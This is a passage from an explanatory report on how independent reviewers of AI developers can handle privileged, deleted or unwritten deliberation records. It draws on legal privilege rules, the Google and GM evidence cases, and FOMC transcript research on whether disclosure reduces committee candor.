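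This testimony is useful evidence that approval procedures can fail and that a board may not get reliable information. It is much weaker evidence of what happened with any one model, because witnesses were recalling events from several years earlier, Murati now runs another AI company, and Musk owns a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not rule on whether OpenAI's safety reviews were adequate.

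If a reviewer asks the lawyers to confirm an executive's claim of legal approval, the advice itself may be privileged. But the lawyers can normally disclose whether they advised on the question, when, and whom they told. OpenAI's witness in the copyright case said that lawyers were involved in the deletion, named the people who took part, and gave the period in which they decided.

### Why showing a reviewer is risky

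In a voluntary review, a developer can refuse to show any document, but it has an especially good reason to withhold a privileged one, because showing it to an outsider usually waives the privilege against everyone. If Larkfield let a reviewer read its lawyer's memo, a customer who later sued could demand the same memo. A confidentiality agreement would not prevent this, because it binds only the people who signed it.

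Companies have asked courts to recognize "selective waiver," which would let them show a privileged document to one outsider and still withhold it from others. The Eighth Circuit accepted this in 1978, in a case where a company had given documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most other federal appeals courts have since rejected it. They reason that privilege exists to encourage frank talks with lawyers, and that a company should not be able to choose which of its opponents see the privileged documents.

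Work product is safer to share, because a company generally loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will get it. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not waived protection by showing work product to its independent auditor, who had a duty of confidentiality. But the First Circuit ruled in 1997 that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had waived it by giving documents to a government audit agency, a potential adversary. A safety reviewer who has promised confidentiality looks more like Dow's auditor, but less so if the reviewer can publish findings or report them to a regulator.

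A bank can give its supervisors privileged information without losing the privilege against anyone else. Congress made this rule in 2006, in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), for information given during supervision to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority. It added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to that list in 2012. The law does not expressly let supervisors demand privileged documents, and banks and regulators have disagreed about whether they can.

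The statute does not cover METR, Apollo Research or a government office that oversees AI. A similar law for AI would be easiest to write for a public regulator with a duty of secrecy. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include private reviewers, who choose their own staff and publish reports. A state law would only partly solve the problem, because federal courts generally apply federal privilege rules to claims under federal law.

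Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal judge can also order that disclosing a document in a pending case does not waive privilege, and the order binds other federal and state courts. In an antitrust case described in eDiscovery Today's *Privilege Was Not Waived* (2022), Meta used such an order to take back nine emails or parts of emails it had already produced. But the disclosure must be connected with litigation before that judge, so a developer that invites a reviewer in before anyone has sued cannot get this kind of order.

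Developers might also argue that candid internal reviews should be privileged even when no lawyer was involved. A federal court in Washington accepted this "self-critical analysis" privilege in 1970 for hospital staff meetings about patient care, but few courts have extended it far. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to routine safety reviews a cruise line had done before a sailor's accident, partly because companies have plenty of other reasons to do them. Larkfield could not count on this privilege to protect its committee's minutes.

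### A working procedure

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a procedure with the developer before the decision. The developer should put its safety reasoning and its legal advice in separate documents. The deployment committee's paper would contain the test results, the threshold determination, the objections and the reasons for the decision. If legal advice affected the outcome, the paper could record that without repeating the advice. A lawyer who votes on the release is taking part in a business decision, so the vote belongs in the committee's record.

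The table applies the rules to documents that Larkfield might hold. The middle column is a prediction, since courts differ and the details matter.

| Document | Likely treatment in a US court | What a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's objection, with a lawyer copied | Not privileged if nobody sought legal advice | The objection and the reply |
| A lawyer's memo on whether the release complies with California law | Privileged | Its date, author and recipients |
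| A lawyer's comments on a draft threshold determination | Courts disagree | The versions before and after the comments |
| An incident report by the usual testers, ordered through a law firm | Probably not work product | The report |
| A lawyer's interview notes for an expected lawsuit | Protected | New interviews with the same people |

The reviewer should also check who is hiring them. If Larkfield's law firm engages the reviewer to help it give legal advice, Larkfield may later claim that the reviewer's report is privileged. That claim is harder to make if the reviewer's contract is with Larkfield itself and grants publication rights in writing.

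The reviewer should require a log of everything the developer withholds as privileged. Each entry should give the document's date, type, author and recipients, the decision it relates to, and enough about its subject to test the claim of privilege. Describing the subject only as "legal advice" is not enough. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit let stand a ruling that 19 Boeing documents were not privileged, because Boeing had not explained what kind of legal advice they contained.

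The privilege log should arrive early enough for the reviewer to challenge it. In March 2026, school districts and state attorneys general said they would seek sanctions against Meta because it had released more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline for gathering evidence. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Meta had originally listed them as privileged. A reviewer with six weeks on site could finish before such a correction came.

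In a lawsuit, a judge can settle a disputed privilege claim by reading the document in private. A voluntary review has no judge, but the developer could hire a lawyer who did not work on the release to check a random sample of the withheld documents. Because that lawyer would be advising the company, the check should not waive privilege. Suppose Larkfield withholds 60 documents and the lawyer finds that 5 out of a sample of 20 are not privileged. At that rate, about 15 of the 60 are wrongly withheld, and Larkfield should recheck them all. The lawyer would still be working for Larkfield, so the reviewer should choose the sample and publish the error rate.

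The final report should explain which questions the missing documents left open. "Larkfield withheld some privileged material" is too vague. The report could instead say, "Larkfield withheld four messages between its lawyer and its chief executive from March 10 to March 12. We could not determine whether the chief executive knew of the engineer's objection before approving the release." If the chief executive answers that question in an interview, the report can include the answer and note that the reviewer could not check it against the messages.

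## Records that were deleted or never written

A privilege log doesn't list messages that no longer exist or conversations that nobody wrote down. American courts can punish some deletions, but they can do little about a discussion that left no record.

### When deletion breaks the rules

Companies may normally delete old messages, but a company that has been sued or can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. Its lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, in which they tell staff to keep relevant material and the IT department to switch off automatic deletion. Losing or destroying evidence despite this duty is called spoliation.

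Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs penalties for lost electronic records. Grimm (2015) lists three conditions for a penalty: the company should have kept the records because it anticipated litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. The duty to keep evidence comes from earlier court decisions, not from the rule.

If all three conditions hold, a judge can order measures no harsher than needed to repair any harm the loss caused the other side. The judge can go further and let a jury assume that the missing records were unfavorable only after finding that the company intended to keep them from being used in the lawsuit.

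Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, automatically deletes chats after 30 days. On April 2, a customer threatens to sue. The messages that the head of safety and the chief executive exchanged from March 10 to March 12 still exist, but the system will start deleting them on April 9.

| What happens next | What a federal judge could do |
|---|---|
| The messages disappear, but the head of safety has emailed copies to a colleague | Nothing under Rule 37(e), because the copies replace them |
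| Lawyers issue a hold on April 3, but the IT staff forget to switch off deletion | Repair any harm, for example by letting the customer tell the jury about the loss |
| The chief executive orders the IT staff to leave deletion on so that the customer never sees the messages | Tell the jury to assume the messages were unfavorable, or decide the case against Larkfield |

If the customer had first complained in May, and Larkfield had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the deletion would have been lawful.

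Before the current rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the assumption that lost records were unfavorable to a company even when the company had only been careless. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) changed this only for electronic records. A company might therefore face a harsher penalty for carelessly throwing away an engineer's paper notebook than for carelessly deleting the same notes from a laptop.

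A voluntary safety review does not by itself trigger any of these duties. A reviewer who wants Larkfield to keep its messages has to put that in the contract.

### Google's disappearing chats

The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) describes how Google's chat system for years deleted employees' messages after 24 hours unless someone clicked a "history on" button. Google also advised employees to copy lawyers on sensitive messages. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential," according to a court filing that Edelman summarizes in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. A baseless privilege label can still delay disclosure until someone challenges it.

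In August 2020 the game developer Epic sued Google over its Android app store. Google told employees to turn chat history on for conversations related to the case, but let them decide which conversations were related. According to Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store and Google Play* (2023), Judge James Donato thought that Google was free to delete chats as quickly as it liked before the lawsuit, but that it had to preserve them afterward and "fell strikingly short."

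Judge Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had intentionally undermined the exchange of evidence. His later order, Northern District of California (2024), repeats that Google willfully failed to keep "relevant, substantive business communications." He told jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. They found against the company in December 2023, though nobody can tell how much this instruction affected the verdict.

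Google changed its chat policy in 2023, but two more judges later considered its earlier conduct. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search. He wrote that the company had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence," but imposed no penalty because he could decide the case without ruling on the chats. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable in an advertising technology case. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that the Justice Department had asked her to penalize the company for destroying evidence. She criticized Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules but declined to impose a penalty "at this juncture," according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025). She added that nobody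 should take this as condoning Google's conduct.

Donato had a jury to instruct, while Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases themselves and found enough surviving evidence to rule against Google. The government would have needed a penalty more if too little evidence had survived, but a judge in that position may also struggle to tell what is missing.

A reviewer has to decide how far to trust the remaining records, and can do so without proving intent. If a system deletes everything after 30 days, the reviewer can infer little from the loss about what the messages contained. Google's employees could choose which chats to keep, so the surviving ones may be those they were happy for others to read.

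### Notes that nobody took at General Motors

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and sometimes disabling the airbags. GM employees had noticed problems with the switch more than a decade earlier. The company's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

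Several employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. No witness could name a lawyer who had told employees not to take notes, and Valukas found no written instruction. He concluded in his 2014 report that the belief had become an urban myth among employees. GM had no clear record of who attended many committee meetings or what they decided. The switch problem had gone through a long series of committees, and Valukas often could not identify who had made a decision.

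NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement between GM and the US road safety regulator, includes slides from a January 2008 training session in which GM told engineers to avoid dozens of "judgment words," including "safety," "serious," "defect" and "rolling sarcophagus." Engineers were to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter," and to say that a defective part "does not perform to design."

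Some of this was good advice. The slides recommended measurements such as "broke & separated 10mm," and praised a driver for reporting that the windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. An engineer can investigate that more easily than a remark that the car is terrifying. But the slides also listed "This is a safety and security issue" among comments that do not help solve problems. That comment could matter a lot, because a carmaker has five working days to notify the regulator once it determines that a defect is safety-related.

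GM's engineers were already treating the stalling cars as a matter of customer convenience by 2005, three years before the training session, so the training cannot explain the original mistake. It could still have discouraged later employees from correcting the mistake.

In the settlement, GM admitted reporting the defect too late and agreed to pay $35 million. It also had to "expressly disavow" statements of this kind in its training, and this duty continues after the order's three-year term. In *GM to engineers*, a GM spokesman told Fox Business that the company's culture had changed since 2008 and that it now had a program encouraging employees to speak up about safety.

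### Whether disclosure rules push debate into speech

The Google and GM cases give some support to the worry that outside access will stop employees from writing down what they think. Mehta linked Google's habits to the scarcity of blunt messages in the search case. Above the Law (2024) quotes him comparing it with the earlier case against Microsoft, in which the government had "nakedly anticompetitive communications".

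Neither case tests the effect of stricter disclosure rules, because nobody compared the same company under weaker and stronger ones. Google's employees may have had fewer damaging things to write. The companies were also worried about regulators and courtroom opponents, not reviewers who had promised confidentiality. AI developers already face lawsuits, so their staff have some reason to write cautiously with or without a reviewer. Letting a reviewer read the records might add little to that caution, unless employees expect the reviewer's copies to end up in court. The next section covers experiments on committees, which provide more direct evidence on candor.

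Avoiding records also harms the company. In 2007, GM assigned an employee to track crashes in which airbags had failed to deploy, but nobody gave him the company's earlier work on stalling, so he had no chance to connect the two problems. A large AI developer that kept no notes would repeat tests and lose track of its own conditions for release, so a large developer is more likely to keep routine records and move its most sensitive conversations to the phone.

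A developer can make it harder to leave decisions unrecorded by requiring a written account of the reasons and unresolved objections before it approves a release. It should also tell employees plainly that it wants notes, because a rumor was enough to stop people at GM from taking them.

### What AI laws make developers keep

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to covering deliberation. Developers that sign this voluntary code agree to document their tests and safeguards. They also agree to keep track of the key decisions they make when assessing and reducing serious risks, so that they can show the EU's AI Office how they followed the code. A short note giving a decision and the reasons for it might satisfy this commitment, even if it left out the objections.

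California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer that redacts its published safety framework or model reports to keep the unredacted information for five years. The requirement does not cover the messages in which staff argued about those documents.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. That requirement would have covered Larkfield's logs of the hacking test but not the committee's discussion of them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

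The yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315 could indirectly cover records of deliberation. Charnock and colleagues quote the bill's requirement that a large developer describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. If a developer promises in its framework that a committee will review each model, an auditor has good reason to ask for evidence that the committee met. The auditor has less reason to ask for a dissenting engineer's messages if the framework does not mention dissent.

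None of these provisions expressly requires a record of minutes, votes or objections. The ordinary duty to preserve evidence is broader, because it can cover any relevant chat message, but it applies only once a company expects a lawsuit.

### Checking whether a file is complete

A reviewer needs to know which records should exist before looking for gaps. Larkfield should provide the deletion settings for each system, a history of changes to them, and a list of any litigation holds. It should also pause deletion on the day it agrees to the review. Charnock and colleagues mention unannounced assessments, which would give a developer less time to alter or delete records. Few developers are likely to agree to them, though.

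The reviewer can then compare the deployment committee's calendar with its minutes. Suppose the calendar shows seven meetings between February 1 and March 20, but Larkfield has minutes for only five. An email confirms that the secretary canceled one of the other two. The remaining meeting took place on March 10, the day the head of safety answered the engineer's objection. The reviewer should ask the people who attended what they discussed, preferably one at a time.

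Numbering can reveal missing documents too. If Larkfield hands over drafts 1, 2, 3 and 5 of its threshold determination, the reviewer should ask for draft 4. It may be on the privilege log, or someone may have started and abandoned it. Some software also skips numbers, so a gap isn't evidence of deletion.

Reviewers should also question message threads that stop just before a decision. Suppose the channel about the hacking test averages 40 messages a day until March 9, has none for the next three days, and becomes busy again on March 13, the day after the final sign-off. If every other channel is also quiet on those days, the cause may be a holiday or a technical fault. If only this one stops, the reviewer should look for a last message such as "call me" and check whether the group moved to another channel.

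These checks work on records that the developer has already selected. To find out what the developer left out, the reviewer needs a sample from a system that nobody sorted for the review, such as the company's email server. Valukas went much further than a sample, gathering 41 million documents from copied hard drives, email servers and shared drives, according to his testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

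Even that search left the public account incomplete. Insurance Journal (2014) reported in November that newly released emails from December 2013, almost two months before the recall, showed GM ordering hundreds of thousands of replacement switch parts. The emails were not in Valukas's 315-page report. His team may have missed them, or seen them and left them out.

A sample takes much less work and can give a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose Larkfield hands over 80 emails about the release. The reviewer picks messages at random from the email server until 30 of them concern the release, and finds that 24 of those are among the 80. This suggests that Larkfield handed over about 80% of the relevant emails and that roughly 20 are missing, though with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The contents of the six missing emails in the sample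 matter more than the percentage, because messages about the unfinished hacking attempts would call for a wider search, while invitations to the launch party would be harmless.

Sampling cannot find a message deleted from every system or a decision that nobody recorded, but examining the product sometimes reveals that a record is missing. GM changed its faulty ignition switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which misled the engineers who later studied the crashes. An investigator working for a victim's family discovered the change by taking two switches apart and comparing them. A reviewer at Larkfield could similarly compare the released model's settings and safeguards with those in the approval papers. Any difference would be a change that the papers do not explain.

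The reviewer should raise gaps while there is still time to fill them, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. If Larkfield cannot fill a gap, the reviewer should use the final report to identify the missing record, give the company's explanation and name the conclusion affected by the gap. For the March 10 meeting, the reviewer could write that Larkfield has no minutes, that two people remember discussing the launch date, and that the reviewer could not establish whether anyone mentioned the engineer's objection.

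## Whether disclosure makes committees less candid

People who expect outsiders to read what they say in a meeting may prepare for it more carefully, or they may keep their disagreements to themselves. Economists call the better preparation "discipline" and the hidden disagreement "conformity." Most of the evidence on how the two compare comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its members learned in 1993 that outsiders would one day read their debates.

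### Why an audience changes what people say

Both effects arise because people care about their reputations. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) summarizes the theory. A member who wants to look competent has more reason to study before a meeting if outsiders can see who is well informed. The same member also has a reason to go along with the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong together. Both pressures should be greatest for newcomers, because outsiders have not yet formed an opinion of them. Members who are sure of their ability may instead exaggerate their disagreement to stand out.

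The effect of disclosure also depends on what the audience sees. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between revealing an expert's choice and revealing how that choice turned out. An employer who learns the outcome can reward experts for being right. But if the employer also sees the choice, experts may ignore what they know and choose what a capable person would be expected to choose.

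This version of Prat's numerical example uses a tester who reports whether AI models are dangerous. Half of all models are dangerous, and half of all testers are skilled. A skilled tester always recognizes a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. An unskilled tester guesses every time. Nobody, including the testers, knows who is skilled.

If the employer learns only whether a report was right, testers do best by reporting what they found, and they are right 62.5% of the time. If the employer also sees the report, it can tell that a tester who calls a dangerous model safe is unskilled, since skilled testers never make that mistake. Calling a safe model dangerous doesn't reveal a tester as unskilled, because skilled and unskilled testers make that mistake equally often. So every tester always reports "dangerous". They are right only half the time, and the employer learns nothing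 about who is skilled.

Here the pressure to seem competent leads people to raise false alarms rather than stay silent. People conform to what their audience takes as a sign of competence, and a reviewer who specializes in AI safety might see a warning as such a sign. If recognizing safe models were the sign of skill instead, every tester would report "safe."

Deliberation records show who argued for what, so they reveal choices more than outcomes. Revealing outcomes can be harmful too, when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden) shows that an expert who will later be judged by results may pick the answer most likely to be true, even when it is not the best basis for a decision. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a tester who wants a good track record will call it safe, though that risk might well justify a delay.

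### The transcripts nobody expected to exist

The FOMC has 19 seats, seven for the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and twelve for the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. One of the governors chairs the committee. All 19 members join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any meeting. Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, would propose an interest rate, hear the others' views and then call a vote.

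Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements," but the committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

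Researchers therefore have a nearly complete record of what members said when they thought nobody would read it, and of what many of the same people said once they knew others would. The change came from outside the committee and surprised most members, so it was not a response to a problem in their debates.

The transcripts also show more disagreement than the votes do. According to corrected figures from Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, 11.8% of the views that voting members expressed on Greenspan's interest rate proposals between 1989 and 1997 were disagreements, compared with 19.3% among members without a vote. The dissent rate in the official votes was 7.5%. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes the same pattern between 1966 and 1990 and attributes the disagreements mainly to different beliefs about how the economy works. A reviewer who sees only a committee's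 votes would miss most arguments of this kind.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. They recorded whether each member spoke for or against Greenspan's proposals from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the study (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found the change in discussions of both the current rate and the committee's "bias," its leaning on future moves.

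Votes, which were already public, did not change. But members became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Before 1993 a member could raise an objection, hear the answers and drop it without the public knowing, but afterward the transcript would show the reversal. Meade and Stasavage suggest that this caution may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate.

### What changed in members' speech

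A count of objections cannot show whether members also prepared better, so Hansen and colleagues analyzed the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, about 5.5 million words. They mainly compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members who were serving when it happened. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, from the discussion of policy, in which members react to the chairman's proposal.

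They measured what members talked about with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same statements, without a preset list of topics. It found 40 topics, including one made up mostly of words about inflation and another of words about trade. The program also estimates how much of each member's speech belongs to each topic. The researchers used these estimates to measure how widely a member's remarks ranged and how closely they matched the committee's average. They also used Meade's record of spoken objections to learn which topics tend to accompany disagreement, and then estimated how likely it was that each member was agreeing with Greenspan.

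After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have read out more prepared remarks and argued with each other less. This could be a loss, since *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) finds that members learn from one another during meetings.

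A before-and-after comparison can mislead, though. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Editing or a recession should affect both groups, but disclosure should affect newcomers more because they have more to prove. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank, who said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

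The table shows how much more behavior changed among newcomers than among colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. The figures are percentages of the committee's average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of remarks about data | +24% | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
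| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the method | 0% to +6%, depending on the method |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers showed discipline when they discussed the economy, bringing more data and raising topics that their colleagues had not. In policy discussions on the same day, they showed conformity. They joined in less often, kept to a narrower range of topics and were less likely to disagree.

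Some of these results are firmer than others. The increase in agreement with Greenspan was about three percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant in a model with 70 topics. The researchers also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of spoken dissent.

The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing had happened. As hoped, almost none of the effects were significant. But newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy still appeared to rise by 47.5%, close to the 48% in the table for the real change. The 47.5% estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 48%.

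The comparison also misses anything that affected everyone equally. If newcomers and veterans had cut back equally on raising awkward questions, it would show no effect.

### Whether discipline outweighed conformity

If newcomers prepared better but held more back, their colleagues might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to determine which by using an influence score. A member scores highly if other influential members go on to discuss the same topics, much as Google's PageRank method ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

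After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to that of veterans, by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% on the following meeting. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, which matters because the committee rarely, if ever, adopted a policy he did not favor. Hansen and colleagues conclude that what newcomers gained by preparing outweighed what they withheld, so discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

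The score measures this only indirectly, because it tracks which topics people discussed, not whether they were right or candid. A newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would bring up next would look influential without having influenced anyone. If a newcomer held back an objection, the score would not reflect it. The results are good evidence that publication did not make newcomers' contributions useless, as Greenspan had feared it would, but weaker evidence that the committee was better off. Hansen and colleagues say that their finding does not show that monetary policy improved.

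*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) goes further and estimates how often members recommended the right policy, using 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. With publication, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among presidents. Yet the paper estimates that publication made members' recommendations more accurate overall.

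In their model, members want to look like impartial experts, so those who habitually favor high or low rates move toward the middle. On this account, some of the lost disagreement was bias that the committee could do without. They don't explain the result by members working harder, since they think preparation matters less on a committee whose members have large staffs.

The estimate depends heavily on the researchers' model. Nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right, so the researchers infer it from economic conditions and the pattern of members' recommendations. With publication, members made better recommendations in recessions but worse ones in booms, and the overall gain assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. An AI developer could not assume that releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one are equally harmful.

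### Debate that moves out of the room

Transcripts cannot show what members said outside the meeting. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) argues that Federal Reserve governors negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements there. It cites the record of formal dissents compiled in *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014). From 1957 to 2013, bank presidents dissented 241 times and governors 208 times, but from 1994 to 2013, governors cast only four of the 76 dissents.

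Governors had therefore gone from an average of 5.5 dissents a year to one every five years, and presidents from 4.6 a year to 3.6. Governors have more chances to settle matters privately because they work in the same buildings as the chair, while the presidents are spread around the country. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

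The counts fit this account but do not prove it. Votes were already public before 1993, and Meade and Stasavage found no effect on them up to 1997. *Governance and Diversity* (Lacker 2024) dates the near disappearance of governors' dissents to the late 1990s, several years after the transcripts became known. The earlier average also includes the late 1970s and early 1980s, when high inflation and unemployment coincided with unusually frequent dissents. Later governors may simply have agreed with the chair more often.

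Other evidence suggests that governors reacted more strongly than presidents. Calomiris and Mamaysky cite a 2015 study by Cannon, which found that members made fewer but longer comments after 1993 and that the change was much greater among governors. The tone of governors' remarks also stopped matching the state of the economy, while the tone of presidents' remarks still matched it. This is consistent with the larger fall in governors' disagreement that Iaryczower and colleagues found.

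Hansen and colleagues reply that the committee's rules discourage the whole committee from meeting informally beforehand. These rules are close to those of the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal law on open meetings. When they dropped every governor except the chair from their data, their main results became stronger, so private talks among governors do not explain the changes in newcomers' speech. The objection remains unanswered for the governors themselves, because no transcript of their private conversations exists.

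That gap matters for AI developers. Members of a deployment committee who share an office and a messaging system are more like the governors than the presidents. They can settle an argument before the meeting, and no open-meetings law discourages this.

### Committees in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each person knows and what the audience sees. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, had pairs of people choose between blue, the default, and red, which required both votes. Some members knew the right answer, while others had only an unreliable hint. Before voting, each pair could hold a straw poll and then chat. An observer rated each member's ability, and members benefited from a high rating.

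Fehrler and Hughes compared three arrangements, in which an observer saw only a pair's decision, the decision and each member's vote, or everything, including the discussion. In their theory, members watched throughout will not admit that they are unsure. They also stick to their straw-poll answer, even after a colleague's answer should have changed their minds, because switching would show that they had only a hint.

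The consequences of disclosure depend on whether the default is to hold or release a model. Suppose two managers must both approve a release, half of all managers are experts who know whether the model is safe, and the rest have a hint that is right 60% of the time. According to the theory, if nobody sees their discussion or individual votes, they release 10% of dangerous models and hold back 10% of safe ones. If an observer sees everything, they release only 4% of dangerous models but hold back 36% of safe ones, because managers who won't change their minds often fail to agree. If release is the default and both managers must agree to stop it, the observed managers release 36% of dangerous models and hold back 4% of safe ones.

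The experiment confirmed the main prediction that pairs would make more wrong decisions when the observer could see everything than when the observer saw only the decision. People were more honest about their uncertainty than the theory predicted, but not enough to remove the difference.

Fehrler and Hughes found that people whose votes were visible but whose discussion was private made about as many mistakes as people who were watched throughout. This result, too, contradicted the theory, which predicted that they would decide as well as people with full privacy. If real committees behave the same way, revealing how each member voted causes much of the harm of full disclosure, even if the discussion stays private.

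The FOMC already published its votes before 1993, so any harm from revealing votes had already occurred when the transcripts came to light. A company that has never shown outsiders how individuals voted might see a larger change than the FOMC did.

The experiment tested candor but not preparation, because participants received their information at the start and could not improve it by working harder. The discipline effect therefore could not occur. The experiment shows that an audience can make a group's decisions worse, but not how the harms and benefits compare in a workplace.

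### How far this applies to AI safety committees

Disclosure could affect candor on a company's safety committee more or less than it did on the FOMC. FOMC members knew that anyone could read their words, with their names attached, but only after five years. A reviewer at an AI developer might read a committee member's message within weeks, while the decision is still controversial, but might be one of only three people who ever see it and might know the writer only by role.

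An AI company's employees also have worries that FOMC members did not. Their messages could help someone sue the company or reveal something useful to a rival. An engineer who embarrasses the company may also fear dismissal, whereas a governor's full term is fourteen years.

This fear differs from the one in the FOMC studies, where members worry about how competent they will look to outsiders. The engineer at Larkfield, the invented AI developer from earlier sections, might not mind what a reviewer thought of the objection to the hacking test, and might even welcome a sympathetic reader, but still worry about how the head of safety would react once a reviewer had read it. None of the studies measures this caution, which could persist even if the reviewer published nothing.

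The difference between prepared and spontaneous discussion probably carries over better. A threshold determination or a written objection resembles the FOMC's discussion of the economy, because its author has time to gather evidence and knows that others will examine it. Expecting an outside reader might well improve such a document. A chat thread is closer to the policy discussion, in which newcomers asked fewer questions and disagreed less. This is another reason for reviewers to start with formal records and request messages only when they have a specific question.

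Hansen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Bank of England. Its interest rate committee tended to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after an eight-year delay.

None of this research compares a committee whose records a confidential reviewer can read with one whose records stay inside the organization. It therefore cannot show how much such a reviewer would reduce candor, or whether better preparation would make up for it. The reduction could be larger than the FOMC results suggest, even though those records were published rather than shown to a confidential reviewer, because FOMC members had safer jobs and already voted in public. The evidence doesn't justify a developer refusing all access because of the chilling effect, or a reviewer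 promising that confidentiality will prevent it.

AI developers could collect better evidence. Researchers could study the FOMC only because its staff had kept transcripts from before members expected any outside readers. Larkfield could let a reviewer compare records from the six months before it announced the review with those from the six months after. If staff wrote nine objections in the first period and three in the second, they might have become more cautious, or Larkfield might have released fewer models. Comparing these staff with a team whose records the reviewer does not read would help separate the two explanations. The reviewer should count questions as well as objections, since newcomers at the FOMC cut back on questions far more than on open disagreement.

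## Protecting the people whose objections are read

An employee who writes down an objection may fear that outsiders will read it, or that the employer will punish them for it. A reviewer can ease the first fear by keeping the text confidential and leaving out the author's name. These steps do little to prevent punishment, because the managers who received the objection already know who wrote it.

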